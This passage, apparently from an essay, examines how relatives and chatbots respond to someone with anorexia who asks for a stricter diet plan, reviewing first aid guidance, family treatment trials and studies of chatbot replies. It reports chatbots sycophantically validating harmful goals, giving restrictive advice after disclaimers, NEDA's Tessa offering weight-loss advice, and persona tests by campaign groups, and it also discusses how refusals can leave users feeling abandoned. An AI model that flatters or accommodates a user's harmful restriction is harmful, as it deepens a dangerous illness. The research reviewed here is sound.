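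The first aid guidelines recommend raising the concern somewhere private and quiet, with no time pressure, and avoiding meals, places full of food, and moments when either person is angry, tired or drinking. One person should do the talking, preferably the one she is most likely to open up to, because a whole family confronting her at once could overwhelm her.

The helper then describes what he has noticed and how he feels about it. NEDA gives the example "I have noticed that you aren't eating dinner with us anymore," and contrasts it with "You're not eating!", which sounds like an accusation and puts people on the defensive. It is harder for her to deny that her brother is worried about her than to deny that she has a problem. NEDA also suggests mentioning changes unrelated to food, which she may find easier to accept. Even if she is proud of restricting, she might agree that she has stopped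 seeing her friends.

Even kind comments on weight and looks are best left out. Beat points out that "You're looking well" may sound like a remark about weight. Gregertsen and colleagues explain that, for some people, looking ill is a way of showing distress they can't put into words, and they fear that everyone will think they are fine once they look healthy. Such a person could take "You're looking well" as a sign that nobody will notice her distress unless she loses more weight. "You're far too thin" is no safer, since she may hear it as praise.

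The first aid guidelines advise against focusing on food, and Beat finds that asking how someone is feeling is more productive than asking about eating. This seems to conflict with NEDA's example, which is about dinner. A helper can probably follow all three by mentioning the missed dinners once, as the reason for concern, and then asking about the rest of the person's life.

Mental Health First Aid Australia also advises against diagnostic labels such as "anorexia nervosa", although the helper may say he is concerned about disordered eating. A friend can't make a diagnosis, and the label gives the person something to argue about. But someone who has never thought of her restriction as an illness may need to hear that it could be one. A friend can suggest this by mentioning disordered eating, without claiming to know which illness she has.

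The guidelines also rule out threats, tricks and appeals to guilt, such as "If you cared about your friends or family, you would eat properly". An ultimatum makes her choose between the helper and the illness, and she may choose the illness if it feels like her protector. Even without an ultimatum, NEDA warns, she may start to avoid someone who becomes too combative about treatment.

Both organisations tell helpers not to promise secrecy. Refusing to promise it can look like a disguised threat, but whether it is one depends on how the helper uses the possibility of telling someone. A helper who says "I can't promise to keep this to myself if I think you're in danger" is letting her know in advance when they might tell someone, while one who says "If you don't stop, I'll tell your parents" is using disclosure as a punishment.

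Even a careful first conversation may go badly. A contributor to Beat's *Helping a loved one recover from an eating disorder* (2024) recalls being horrible to relatives who were trying to help: "No matter what people said, it was the wrong thing." She believed they wanted to take away the feeling of lightness and power that anorexia gave her. The first aid guidelines list a similar reason for anger or denial, along with not seeing the behaviour as a problem, not feeling ready to change and finding it hard to trust people.

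If she wants to end the conversation, the helper should let her, and tell her that she can talk to him another time. Beat advises raising the subject again as soon as possible. NEDA recommends regular check-ins as a middle ground between forcing the issue and ignoring it. If she denies any trouble with eating but admits to depression or insomnia, the first aid guidelines suggest encouraging her to get help for that. She then sees a professional without first having to agree that she has an eating disorder.

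A chatbot can follow some of this advice with the woman in the example. It hasn't watched her miss meals, but it can start from her own remark about restricting. It can't promise to raise the subject again. The first aid guidelines also advise against having this conversation by text message, chat or email, because the helper learns too little about the person's reaction and safety. A chatbot can't arrange to meet her as a friend could, so it has to ask about things a friend might see, such as whether she has been fainting.

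### What the advice rests on

Most of this advice comes from agreement among experts. The original first aid guidelines came from a Delphi study, in which people rate statements separately over several rounds to find where they agree. In *First aid for eating disorders*, Hart, Jorm and colleagues (2009) recruited 36 clinicians, 27 carers and 22 people with experience of an eating disorder. They accepted a statement as a guideline only if at least 80% of each panel rated it essential or important, and 200 of the 456 statements met that threshold.

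The rule gave each panel a veto. Five of the 22 people with experience of an eating disorder could block a statement that every clinician and carer supported. Advice that passed is therefore unlikely to strike most patients as insulting or most clinicians as dangerous. Agreement doesn't show that the advice works, and Hart and colleagues called for research to test it. People who still value their anorexia also seem less likely to join such a panel than people who have come to regret it, so the panel may not represent the people who are hardest to approach.

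The 2024 guidelines are an update by the same method, with panellists from ten wealthy countries. When Iranian researchers adapted an earlier version, described in *Adaptation of mental health first aid guidelines for eating disorders for Iran*, their panels accepted 185 of the 204 original items. They changed or dropped more items in the section on approaching someone than in any other. The researchers had to consider factors such as religious fasting, distrust of strangers and the influence of family and friends. How to open the conversation may therefore depend more on culture than the warning signs do, so a chatbot with users in many countries can't assume that one script suits them all.

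*Mental health first aid for eating disorders* (Hart, Jorm and Paxton, 2012) is a pilot study of a training course for the public. It had no control group and used questionnaires to measure changes in trainees' knowledge, attitudes and behaviour. Such a study can show that trainees feel better prepared to help, but not that the people they approach are more likely to get treatment.

None of these sources cites a trial showing that "I" statements, a private setting or avoiding labels makes someone with anorexia more likely to accept help. The closest trial is Miller's comparison of confrontational and motivational check-ups for drinkers, which supports a gentle tone but provides little evidence about these specific techniques. Treatment in which parents take charge of meals has much better evidence, from randomised trials.

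### How relatives can help the illness continue

Suppose a 15-year-old with anorexia is frightened of the dinner her mother has cooked. She cries, and her mother makes her something smaller. Both feel better right away, so the same thing is likely to happen the next evening, and within a few weeks the family may be planning every meal around the girl's fears.

This is accommodation, which means adjusting to a person's symptoms in ways that relieve distress in the moment but help the illness continue. It can also involve answering the same anxious question about her body many times a day, or letting her decide what everyone else eats. Beat says families fall into these routines inadvertently and are not at fault. The first aid guidelines similarly warn parents that empathy for a child can lead them to support the disordered eating without meaning to.

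Another mother might lose her temper and call her daughter selfish. Gregertsen and colleagues note that carers and therapists may mistake resistance for stubbornness or misbehaviour when it is an expected part of an illness the patient values. Criticism gives a girl who already feels ashamed another reason to feel bad, and if she restricts to calm herself, she may then restrict more.

In 2006, Janet Treasure and Ulrike Schmidt published the account of anorexia behind the Maudsley model. They proposed that other people's responses can help keep the illness going, alongside patients' own rigid thinking and belief that it benefits them. Himmerich and colleagues, who include Treasure, give criticism and "enabling of behaviours" as examples of such responses.

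Over-protection belongs with accommodation in this account. A parent who takes over everything that might upset her daughter spares her some distress but gives her fewer chances to learn that she can cope, so anorexia remains the one area where she feels capable. Criticism and over-protection often occur in the same household, and sometimes in the same parent, who gives in for several evenings and then loses their temper.

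Much of the evidence for this account comes from questionnaires and interviews, which can't easily establish what causes what. Relatives of a very ill person have more to worry about, so her illness may lead them to criticise and accommodate more. The influence probably runs both ways, with each bad meal making the next one harder.

In a London trial of only 40 families, Ivan Eisler and his colleagues tested whether family therapy worked better when the therapist saw parents and child together or separately. Adolescents whose mothers were highly critical did better with separate sessions. A later British trial tested a self-help programme, with telephone coaching, that taught relatives of adults in hospital with anorexia to criticise less and accommodate the illness less. The patients seemed to benefit, but only slightly. Changing how relatives respond is therefore worthwhile, but it is unlikely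 to be enough for someone who has been ill for years.

A chatbot that wrote a stricter plan for the woman in the example would also be accommodating her. She would feel relieved for a while, but the plan would help her keep restricting.

### Signs that call for help the same day

Waiting until someone is ready to talk makes sense only while she is physically safe. British doctors can use the Royal College of Psychiatrists' guidance, *Medical Emergencies in Eating Disorders*, to recognise when she isn't. It covers every eating disorder and patients of all ages. *Assessment and management of medical emergencies in eating disorders* (Mughal, de Lusignan and colleagues, 2023) traces the guidance to the death of a 19-year-old woman with anorexia. In 2017 the ombudsman who investigates complaints about the health service responded to her death with a report called *Ignoring the Alarms*, and the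 College then replaced its older guidance, which covered only anorexia.

The College's guidance relies partly on blood tests and heart recordings, but friends and relatives can notice many signs of danger without any equipment. Mental Health First Aid Australia tells them always to seek emergency help if the person:

- faints, collapses, has a seizure or is too weak to walk
- has chest pain, trouble breathing, or a very slow or irregular heartbeat
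- is confused, disoriented, or sees or believes things that aren't real
- has cold, clammy skin or a very low body temperature
- has painful muscle spasms
- vomits several times a day, or has blood in her vomit, urine or stools
- is suicidal or has injured herself

The Royal College's signs of high risk also include very rapid weight loss, refusal of all food or drink, and difficulty sitting up or standing from a squat without using the arms. Each is a reason to contact a doctor the same day, even if nothing on the other list applies.

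Any of this can be an emergency at any weight. Normal test results don't prove that she is safe, and NEDA warns families not to rely on blood tests alone. Relatives who take her to hospital for any reason should tell the staff they suspect an eating disorder, since a doctor could easily miss it in someone of ordinary weight who says she has a stomach bug.

The absence of these signs is not a reason to wait. According to BMJ Best Practice's *NICE summary*, a doctor who still suspects an eating disorder after a first assessment should refer the patient immediately to a specialist community service. Doctors should not use a single measure, such as body mass index or the length of the illness, to decide whether to offer treatment. A patient who hears that she is not yet thin enough for treatment may take the threshold as a target and try to reach it.

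If the woman in the example mentions that she fainted that morning, a chatbot should tell her plainly that she needs medical help today. It can say this kindly, but her feelings about restricting can wait until she has seen someone. According to the first aid guidelines, a very unwell person may not be able to arrange help for herself, because malnutrition can affect her thinking. So the chatbot could also ask whether anyone nearby could take her.

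### When parents take charge of meals

The guidelines set a lower threshold for action when the person is under 18. Disordered eating does more physical harm to children and adolescents than to adults, and can permanently affect their development. Mental Health First Aid Australia tells parents to have a doctor assess a child as soon as possible if she shows warning signs, and to be prepared to take responsibility for finding treatment, because young people often don't want it. Parents should encourage the child to see the doctor rather than force her, unless she has lost a lot of weight, is significantly underweight or shows any other sign of an emergency.

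Parents also have more legal power than other helpers. NEDA notes that parents in the United States can often require treatment for a child without going to court, even if the child sees no need for it. A teenager worried about a friend doesn't have this power, so the first aid guidelines advise telling a trusted adult, even if the friend objects.

Family-based treatment relies on parents' authority. In the first phase, parents decide what their child eats, serve it and stay with her until she has eaten it. The therapist coaches them, often during a meal the family brings to the clinic, and doesn't look for the cause of the illness or blame anyone for it. As the child gains weight and eats with less struggle, the parents gradually hand control back to her. The last phase deals with ordinary adolescent concerns, such as friends and independence.

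Parents using this approach don't have to wait for her to want to recover. They can start with tonight's dinner, and she may begin to see reasons to recover only after she has regained some weight.

In 2010 James Lock, Daniel Le Grange and their colleagues reported the best-known trial of this approach, with 121 patients aged 12 to 18 at two American centres. Half had family-based treatment. The others had individual therapy that helped them understand and tolerate their emotions and encouraged them to take charge of their own eating. Both groups had 24 hours of treatment over a year. Full remission required both a nearly normal weight and eating disorder symptoms close to the average for healthy people.

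| Time of assessment | In full remission after family-based treatment | In full remission after individual therapy |
|---|---|---|
| End of treatment | 42% | 23% |
| One year later | 49% | 23% |

The difference narrowly missed statistical significance at the end of treatment but was significant a year later. Even then, about half of those who had the family treatment were not in full remission. When the researchers reassessed 79 of the patients two to four years after treatment, nine more from the individual therapy had reached remission, compared with one more from the family treatment. Part of the family treatment's advantage may therefore be that it works sooner.

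Le Grange and his colleagues then tested whether the adolescent needs to attend the family sessions. In an Australian trial with 107 adolescents, one group had standard family-based treatment. In the other, the therapist saw only the parents, while a nurse briefly checked the adolescent's weight and health. At the end of treatment, 43% of the parents-only group were in remission, compared with 22% of the standard group. A year later the rates were 37% and 29%, and the difference was no longer statistically significant. Parents can evidently make progress without their child taking part in therapy, so the child's lack of motivation is a poor reason to delay treatment.

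The American Psychiatric Association recommends family-based treatment for adolescents with anorexia, and for young adults who have an involved carer. But every family in the trials of this treatment had agreed to take part and could attend regularly. The treatment is harder for a parent who works evenings, and it may be unsuitable for a child who is in danger at home.

### Kind words and firm limits

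Advising a friend not to argue is consistent with advising a parent to insist on dinner, because the first is about how to speak and the second is about what has to happen. A parent can insist on the meal without criticising her daughter.

The mother of the frightened 15-year-old could say, "I can see how scared you are. This is dinner tonight, and I'll sit with you while you eat it." This acknowledges her daughter's fear without accommodating it by making a smaller meal, and without calling her selfish. If her daughter says that she isn't ill, the mother doesn't need to reply, because dinner doesn't depend on them agreeing about that. Parents have less reason to be confrontational once they have decided what will happen and are no longer hoping to persuade.

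NEDA advises carers to stay calm, confident, consistent and compassionate at meals. Family members should eat the same food, though portions may differ, and avoid talking about nutrition, weight and appearance. They can also ask the person beforehand what would help at a hard moment. In NEDA's example, someone wants to be reminded that she hopes to go to summer camp. Her parent can mention this when she gets stuck, which brings in one of her own reasons for eating without making the meal depend on that reason. After the meal, the family might play a game or watch television together, since the urge to make up for eating can be strong.

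A therapist's non-negotiable limits, such as a regular blood test, work similarly. The first aid guidelines advise parents to tell a child clearly and honestly what to expect from treatment, and to understand her resistance as fear. A parent who remembers that her daughter is frightened will probably find it easier to enforce the limit without getting angry.

The woman in the example is an adult, so nobody can take charge of her meals in this way. The first aid guidelines leave decisions about treatment to her unless the law allows others to step in, for instance when her life is in danger. Himmerich and colleagues recommend involving the family in every patient's treatment, but an adult has to consent to it. A chatbot could ask whether there is someone she would want to eat with or talk to about how she has been feeling.

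If she turned out to be 15, the chatbot still couldn't supervise a meal or ring her parents, but it should change its advice to encourage her to tell a parent, or another adult she trusts if she can't talk to her parents. It should also be honest with her about the reason, which is that at her age an adult can arrange treatment and help her eat before she feels ready to do either for herself.

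## The harm of giving the help that is asked for

A mother who cooks a smaller dinner for her frightened daughter gives in for one evening and can see how her daughter is doing the next day. A chatbot that writes the stricter plan for the woman in the example gives her instructions for many meals and doesn't see the results. The plan may also affect what she believes about restricting, because she may regard the chatbot as an expert.

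### How compliance can make the illness worse

The most obvious harm is that a plan settles in advance what she will eat, which leaves fewer moments when she might relent. All the women in the Norwegian interviews had wanted to recover at some time, often briefly, and a written plan makes it harder to act on that wish. She is also unlikely to be satisfied with the plan for long. *From Symptoms to Systems* (Winecoff and Klyman, 2025) notes that patients often lower their goal weights as they lose weight.

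The plan also looks like approval. The woman can dismiss her sister's worry as jealousy, but a chatbot has no obvious motive, so she may take its plan as a neutral opinion that eating less is reasonable. Winecoff and Klyman cite research in which users found generative AI more authoritative or easier to understand than other digital sources, and thought less critically about its answers. One psychologist they interviewed warned that people with anorexia may turn even general information about a normal diet into rules.

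Approval can do harm even when it comes without diet advice. Ellen Fitzsimmons-Craft, who researches eating disorders, told Winecoff and Klyman about an early version of a chatbot that asked users to name something they appreciated about themselves. Its designers had set it to respond positively to any answer. Some users named a visible sign of their own thinness, and the team had to redesign the chatbot.

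Friends and therapists are not always available, but a chatbot answers in private, at any hour and as often as the person likes. A quarter of Americans use chatbots many times a day, according to *Chatbots Are Dangerous for Eating Disorders* (2025), a commentary in Psychiatric Times. Someone who is anxious about a meal could ask for reassurance before, during and after it. Such reassurance is a form of accommodation, and a chatbot can keep giving it after a relative would have tired.

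The chatbot may also agree with her more as the conversation goes on. Developers train chatbots to be helpful, which also makes them sycophantic, meaning they tend to go along with whatever the user believes or wants. Danielle Schlosser of mpathic told Axios that this becomes a problem when the user's goal could harm them. If the chatbot's first reply accepts that restricting is the woman's talent, its later replies build on that, and she may ask for more because nothing has made her hesitate. Winecoff and Klyman point out that harm can build up over many exchanges that each look harmless. In one of their examples, a commercial chatbot first steered a user towards a broader view of body image but later encouraged them to keep thinking about a supposed flaw.

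Winecoff and Klyman also describe a ten-day study by Choi and colleagues (2025) of a chatbot meant to help people manage an eating disorder. Participants valued being able to talk without being judged, and they trusted the chatbot highly. But it sometimes echoed or intensified harmful ways of thinking, for instance by drawing attention to weight or supporting a diet. Someone who wants to keep her eating disorder would probably express more harmful thoughts for a chatbot to agree with.

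### Seven kinds of harm

Amy Winecoff works at the Center for Democracy & Technology, a civil society organisation in Washington, and Kevin Klyman at Stanford University. They interviewed 15 clinicians, researchers and advocates with expertise in eating disorders, and sorted the risks these experts described into seven categories:

- general advice about diet and health, such as a meal plan or a "healthy" weight, from a chatbot that doesn't know who is asking
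- encouragement of disordered behaviour, including practical guidance on clearly harmful practices
- help with hiding symptoms from other people
- "thinspiration", meaning images or text that present thinness or weight loss as something to aspire to
- reinforcement of negative beliefs about oneself, including unfavourable comparisons with others
- excessive focus on the body, which even a relaxation exercise can encourage
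- narrow ideas about who gets eating disorders

Providing the stricter plan would most clearly encourage disordered behaviour, but a compliant reply could do harm in other ways. If the chatbot congratulates the woman on her discipline, it presents restriction as something to aspire to. If it agrees that restricting is the one thing she is good at, it also agrees that she is good at nothing else, which is a negative belief about herself even though she states it with pride.

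General advice is the hardest category to handle because the same sentence can be harmless to most people and harmful to a few. Brittany Matheson, a clinician at Stanford, gave the example of a doughnut for breakfast, which may be a poor choice for someone with diabetes but the healthiest one available for someone with anorexia. The experts disagreed about whether weight-loss advice ever does more good than harm.

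NEDA had this problem with its chatbot, Tessa, which was supposed to give only replies that specialists had written in advance. Winecoff and Klyman report that the company supplying the technology replaced this system with a generative model without NEDA's knowledge. Tessa then began giving weight-loss advice to people who had come to an eating disorder charity for support, and NEDA shut it down in 2023. Much of that advice might have passed as ordinary on a fitness website, so a safety test that looks only for openly dangerous content could miss it. An early version of an industry benchmark from MLCommons explicitly excluded dieting advice from its eating disorder category.

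The seven categories describe experts' worries, and Winecoff and Klyman say they have no evidence on how common or severe each harm is. They first recruited people they already knew. They did not interview patients as such, partly because discussing harmful exchanges with a chatbot might upset someone who had been ill. Patients who value anorexia might have named other harms, or might have described some of these as benefits.

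### Tests of chatbots' replies

*Generative AI for eating disorders* (Yim et al., 2026) compared AI replies with replies people had written in online eating disorder communities. According to Wang and colleagues' summary, the two differed systematically in length, politeness, empathy and variety of meaning. A clinical review found that some AI replies reinforced disordered behaviour, gave overgeneralised health advice, showed bias or missed emotional cues. The study did not systematically test which features of the question, the user or the model made a harmful reply more likely.

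In *Food Noise & False Safety*, Pucci, Hemendinger and colleagues (2026) set out to test this with 11,712 prompts, each combining a background with a request. Ordinary backgrounds included wanting to eat well or lose weight. Risky backgrounds mentioned an eating disorder, sometimes with a misleading claim about the situation. Ordinary requests included asking for a day's meal plan or whether one may eat a certain food. Risky requests included asking for a severely restrictive plan, but most of their wordings were questions about whether one may eat something that isn't food, such as chalk.

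The researchers gave every prompt to three open-weight models, Llama 3.1, Qwen 2.5 and Gemma 2, in versions small enough to run on a single graphics card. These models date from 2024 and are far less capable than the leading chatbots of 2026, so the failure rates below are a poor guide to what a user of a current commercial chatbot would receive. How the models failed may be more informative than how often they did.

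Across the full set of replies, the models refused risky requests far more often when the background was also risky. With an ordinary background, Qwen never refused a risky request outright, Gemma did so 2% of the time and Llama 16%. With a risky background, these rates rose to 70%, 83% and 97% for the same kinds of request. The woman in the example asks for a stricter plan without mentioning an illness, so her message is closest to a risky request with an ordinary background, which these models rarely refused. But many of the risky requests weren't about food, so Gemma and Llama may have refused restrictive plans more often than these averages suggest.

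A clinician who co-wrote the paper then rated 268 of the replies as safe or unsafe. Pucci and colleagues report that only 44.7% were safe, but in their detailed counts this percentage covers only the 208 replies that contained advice, of which 93 were safe. The clinician rated the other 60, all full refusals, as safe in the sense that they contained nothing harmful. Including them raises the safe share to 153 of 268, or 57%.

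Adding up the counts for the three models shows where the unsafe advice was:

| Background | Request | Replies with advice | Rated unsafe |
|---|---|---|---|
| Ordinary | Ordinary | 68 | 15 (22%) |
| Ordinary | Risky | 63 | 45 (71%) |
| Risky | Ordinary | 38 | 31 (82%) |
| Risky | Risky | 39 | 24 (62%) |

The highest rate of unsafe replies, 82%, was for ordinary requests with a risky background, such as someone with anorexia asking whether she can eat butter. Much of this is due to the clinician's standard, under which a reply could count as unsafe for discussing portions or fat content, or just for giving permission that a person with an eating disorder may come to depend on. So the figure doesn't mean that the models usually told people to starve. Some clinicians might think a plain "yes, you can" is a good answer to someone frightened of butter, at least the first time she asks. Only one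 person rated safety, so the study can't show how much clinicians would disagree about such replies.

The 268 replies also don't seem to represent the replies to all 11,712 prompts. Across all the prompts with a risky background, Qwen refused about half of the ordinary requests and 70% of the risky ones. In the clinician's sample, it refused none of 45. Chance would almost never produce such a gap, so the sample probably contained a different mix of prompts. The share of unsafe replies in the full set could be higher or lower than in the sample.

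Pucci and colleagues also counted "food noise", their name for language about dieting, restriction and food rules, and found it in nearly all compliant replies. This finding is less alarming than it sounds because their word list includes "fresh", "apple" and "vegetables", which almost any sensible reply about dinner would contain.

### Warnings followed by the plan

The failure in this study that matters most for the woman in the example is disclaimer compliance, in which a model recommends a doctor or an eating disorder specialist but then gives actionable advice, such as a meal structure or a list of foods. The clinician rated these replies unsafe when the advice was clinically risky, regardless of the disclaimer.

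It is hard to tell from the study how common disclaimer compliance was. The researchers labelled only 10 of the 268 replies "partial refusals", meaning that they started to decline but then gave dietary advice anyway. Replies that opened with a caution and then answered directly were not counted as refusals, so the ten cases leave out some disclaimer compliance.

The warning works best for someone who doesn't know about the danger. Developers might defend it as a way to inform an adult and let her decide, but the woman may already know that anorexia kills people and be sure that her own case isn't serious, or she may not think that a warning about eating disorders applies to her. She might even take it as a sign that the plan is strict enough to work. Winecoff and Klyman similarly argue that people with eating disorders often process information in a biased way and may not read a disclaimer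 as its developer intended. None of these studies tested how patients respond to one.

Open-weight models newer than those of 2024 also gave harmful advice in the tests by Wang and colleagues. Results are somewhat better for leading commercial models. GeekWire reports that in mpathic's tests on suicide, eating disorders and misinformation, these models generally avoided harmful replies but still fell short of what a clinician would consider adequate.

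### Invented teenagers and real patients

Campaign groups have tested commercial chatbots. The Center for Countering Digital Hate's *AI and Eating Disorders* (2023) reported that popular AI tools generated harmful content about eating disorders 41% of the time. For *Fake Friend* (2025), the same organisation posed as teenagers and asked a chatbot about subjects including eating disorders, self-harm and drugs. Common Sense Media (2025), working with a Stanford laboratory, called four leading chatbots fundamentally unsafe for supporting teenagers' mental health, largely because they failed to recognise signs of illness.

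Persona tests show what a young person could get from a chatbot by asking. They can't show how often this happens, because the testers choose the questions. The 41% figure is a share of replies to those questions, not of real conversations. Developers also replace their models so often that a result from 2023 is mainly of historical interest.

Clinicians whom Pucci and colleagues consulted said that adolescents and young adults with eating disorders are increasingly aware of chatbots and sometimes use them for guidance. One therapist compared chatbots to an "instructional magazine", particularly in the early stages of an illness. The clinicians were very concerned about patients whose illness is ego-syntonic. They thought these patients avoid ordinary care and may seek support from an AI that won't challenge their beliefs, even if they have to mislead it.

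This evidence is the closest match to the woman in the example, but it is anecdotal, and Pucci and colleagues do not say how many patients the clinicians had in mind. Clinicians also hear only from people who reach a clinic and are willing to talk about their chatbot use. They may hear less from people a chatbot helped to recognise their illness early, or from people it helped to stay away from clinics.

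### When information might protect her

Even someone who accepts all of this could argue that the woman will restrict her eating no matter what the chatbot does, so it should at least make her restriction less dangerous. This is harm reduction, best known from services that give clean needles to people who inject drugs. Winecoff and Klyman quote Erin McAweeney, who researches online communities, as saying that when a platform removes everything about eating disorders, "you're taking away really important harm reduction content as well."

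The comparison with needles works only in part. A clean needle prevents infection without making the drug any stronger. In anorexia, much of the danger comes from the restriction itself, which can't be made safe. Knowledge can still reduce some dangers. Someone who recognises the signs of an emergency is more likely to get to a hospital in time, even if she has no intention of eating more.

One way to tell whether information is protective is to imagine that the woman keeps eating exactly as much as she does now. The information is protective if it would make her safer in that case without making it easier for her to eat less or to keep restricting for longer. The signs that call for a doctor the same day clearly pass this test, as does the fact that a person can be in danger at an ordinary weight. The stricter plan fails because its purpose is to change how much she eats.

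A more moderate diet plan fails too. It might reduce the harm if she would otherwise follow a harsher one, but the chatbot doesn't know what she eats now, can't check her blood or heart, and can't make her stick to it. She could treat the plan as an approved minimum and try to eat even less.

A harder case is when she writes that she gets dizzy every afternoon and asks what she could take to get through the day. Something that eased the dizziness might prevent a fall, but it could also remove the symptom most likely to send her to a doctor, and so help her restrict for longer while her heart or blood salts got worse. The chatbot should therefore not recommend a product for the dizziness. It should tell her that dizziness can be a sign of a problem that only an examination and tests can detect, that she needs a prompt medical check, and that fainting is an emergency. If she mentions that she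 already takes something dangerous, telling her so protects her without helping her restrict.

In the other hard case, she has eaten very little for a long time, wants to start eating properly again, and asks whether she can do it all at once. A malnourished person can become seriously ill when she begins to eat more, which is why doctors monitor patients closely at that stage. Knowing this could save her life, but it could also give her a reason to put off eating, and the part of her that values anorexia may be looking for one. The chatbot should still tell her, because withholding the information would leave her in danger when she tries to recover. It should present the risk as a reason to contact a doctor that day and begin with medical help, and add that continuing to restrict is also dangerous.

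The chatbot should answer the dizziness question with some of the relevant information and withhold the rest. In the second case she needs all of the relevant information, and the risk is in how the chatbot presents it. A rule that allowed or forbade whole topics would lead to the wrong response in both cases.

A defender of harm reduction could object that this line is too strict, since keeping someone alive longer while she restricts also gives her more time to recover. The long-term recovery figures give that argument some weight. It is stronger for a doctor who can see her regularly and adjust her care than for a chatbot that may never hear from her again. The chatbot studies described here did not test whether protective information makes people with anorexia safer, or whether some of them use it to restrict for longer.

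### The missing link to patients

All the tests above rate replies. None followed people with anorexia to find out whether a chatbot's advice changed how much they ate, how ill they became or whether they sought treatment. Nandini Datta, a clinician at Stanford whom Winecoff and Klyman interviewed, expects that young people who use AI to support dangerous restriction may get sick faster than those who don't. Her prediction is reasonable, since she treats such patients, but these tests did not check it.

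Comparing patients who use chatbots with patients who don't would not show whether chatbots cause harm. People who are more ill may ask for more advice, so heavy users could be in worse health even if the chatbot had no effect. It would be better for researchers to recruit people early, ask permission to read their conversations, and record their eating, weight and hospital admissions over the following months. Researchers could not ethically assign anyone to receive harmful plans, but they could randomly assign users to a chatbot's usual replies or more careful ones, with medical monitoring for both groups, and see whether those given the more careful replies did better.

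Even without such studies, a developer has much better grounds for withholding a stricter diet plan than for withholding ordinary information about food. The medical danger of severe restriction is well established, and the plan can succeed only by getting the woman to eat less. The main uncertainty is whether she would have done so anyway. With general diet advice, it is also uncertain whether the advice would harm her at all, and healthy people have good uses for it.

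## What refusals and helpline referrals achieve

A chatbot that refuses to write the stricter plan does not help the woman in the example restrict her eating. If it adds a helpline number, it also tells her where to find people who know about eating disorders. Either reply may end the conversation, so its effect depends on how she takes it and, if she was given a number, whether she calls.

### The case for refusing

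A refusal gives the person no plan to follow or tighten later, and no praise for their discipline. A chatbot that won't discuss the subject also can't gradually adopt their view of it. Developers can check a refusal more easily than a long conversation, because a short fixed reply is the same in the first message as in the fiftieth. In the study by Pucci and colleagues, the clinician rated every full refusal safe.

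In Psychiatric Times, the psychiatrist Allen Frances and a student co-author argue that validation helps with some problems but often makes eating disorders worse. They advise patients to stay away from AI therapists and companions until someone builds safe ones. This is professional opinion, and it only partly supports refusal, because they also want chatbots to test a patient's beliefs against reality, which a refusal alone doesn't do.

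Models have not refused consistently. In Pucci and colleagues' study, Llama refused 82% of all prompts that mentioned "anorexia nervosa", 73% of those that mentioned "anorexia" and 41% of those that mentioned binge eating disorder. Someone who gets an answer one day and a refusal the next may conclude that the refusal has little to do with her safety.

### What the safety rating leaves out

The researchers wrote the prompts themselves, so the clinician rated the text of each reply without seeing how a real user reacted to it. A refusal could pass because its words were harmless, even if a real user would have closed the chat feeling ashamed.

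The rating is also weak evidence of whether the chatbot should have refused the request. Gemma refused 94% of ordinary requests that came with a risky background, and the clinician rated all 23 of these refusals in the sample safe. But someone with anorexia who asks whether she can eat butter may take a refusal to mean that she shouldn't.

The clinicians Pucci and colleagues consulted did not think refusal was enough. They wanted replies to balance empathy with safety, and warned that sending people to an official factsheet alone may not work, especially for isolated users looking for validation.

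### How people rate different refusals

In experiments, people dislike refusals, and they dislike the shortest ones most. Zheng, Hu and colleagues (2025), in *Let Them Down Easy!*, asked 480 Americans to put questions to a chatbot while playing someone with either a harmless or a harmful reason for asking. The chatbot gave one of five kinds of reply:

- a bare refusal
- a refusal with a reason
- a refusal with an offer of related information
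- a vague answer with no usable detail
- a full answer

Participants liked full answers best and bare refusals least. Vague answers came second and lowered ratings less than half as much as bare refusals did.

These ratings are a poor guide to what the woman in the example should receive. Participants preferred full answers even when they were playing someone with a harmful reason for asking, and she would presumably prefer to get her plan. The vague answer was also popular partly because the researchers designed it to look like compliance. A chatbot that partially declines says openly what it is withholding, and may lose some goodwill by doing so. The closest of the five replies to a partial decline, a refusal with an offer of related information, was rated higher than a bare refusal but lower than the vague answer.

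An earlier experiment by Wester and colleagues had a similar result. According to *You Shouldn't Have Asked* (2026), people found brief denials more frustrating and less useful than replies that gave information or redirected them. This is some reason to expect people to respond better to a helpline referral than to a bare refusal.

In *When AI Says "I Am Unable to Answer"*, Nahar, Lee and colleagues (2026) showed each of 599 people 18 exchanges with a chatbot that never, occasionally or frequently refused to answer. Giving a reason made people more satisfied with occasional refusals, but not with frequent ones. Participants were more satisfied with false answers than with refusals, although they recognised that the false answers were less accurate.

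The chatbot in that study said it was unable to answer, for instance because it had found conflicting information. People may react differently when a chatbot could answer but refuses. If the result also applies to refusals, a woman who asks for the plan five times in an evening would get little comfort from hearing the reason again.

### Whether refusals make people feel abandoned

The experiments did not set out to recruit people in distress. *Beyond the Single Turn* (Tang, Qian and colleagues, 2026) surveyed 32 people who used chatbots for mental health support and 21 mental health professionals, then interviewed six of the users and ten of the professionals. The study did not focus on eating disorders.

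Survey participants rated examples of refusals from 1 (extremely harmful) to 7 (extremely helpful). Users gave an average of 3.64 and professionals 4.07, both close to the midpoint of 4, though individual ratings varied widely. Across the two groups, participants expected better effects in the long term (4.07) than in the short term (3.49). Most of the examples came from bad experiences described online or in the news, which probably lowered the ratings. The survey therefore gives little reason to think refusals usually do harm.

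The interviews show how a refusal can hurt. One user felt shame when the chatbot said it couldn't discuss a subject. Another had been talking about getting tired after a drink as he grew older, and the chatbot told him to see a doctor. He felt "infantilized" because he already knew he could see one. A third felt he was losing a friend when the chatbot sent him for help. He later decided it had been right and wished he had listened sooner, but he lived ten minutes from a hospital and crisis centre.

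Gentler wording did not always help. The user who described feeling shame came to prefer blunt refusals because she could tell when the chatbot was refusing. When it steered her away from a subject while seeming to continue the conversation, she found it harder to know what had gone wrong.

These are first-hand reports of distress, but six people who volunteered for a study can't show how common it is. The professionals mostly made predictions. One expected a hopeless or depressed person to conclude that "even the AI doesn't want to help me". Another said that giving only a crisis number could feel like the chatbot "hanging up on them". They generally supported referrals anyway, because they thought it riskier for a chatbot to handle a crisis itself.

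Ni and Yang (2025), in *Even GPT Can Reject Me*, use the term "Abrupt Refusal Secondary Harm" for the damage a sudden refusal can do. They compare such a refusal to a therapist ending treatment without preparing the patient, and suggest it could put people off seeking help from anyone. They illustrate this with an anonymous social media post and present the idea as a framework for others to test. Researchers have measured how much people dislike refusals, but the claim that refusals deter people from seeking help rests here on theory and clinicians' judgement.

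### Resistance to being told what to do

A referral can also provoke reactance, the resistance people feel when someone seems to take away a choice. *Polite But Boring?* (Cox, Wester and van Berkel, 2026) measured reactance in 158 people who imagined going against recommended behaviour, such as having a large pizza when they were supposed to be eating more vegetables. A chatbot then tried to change their minds.

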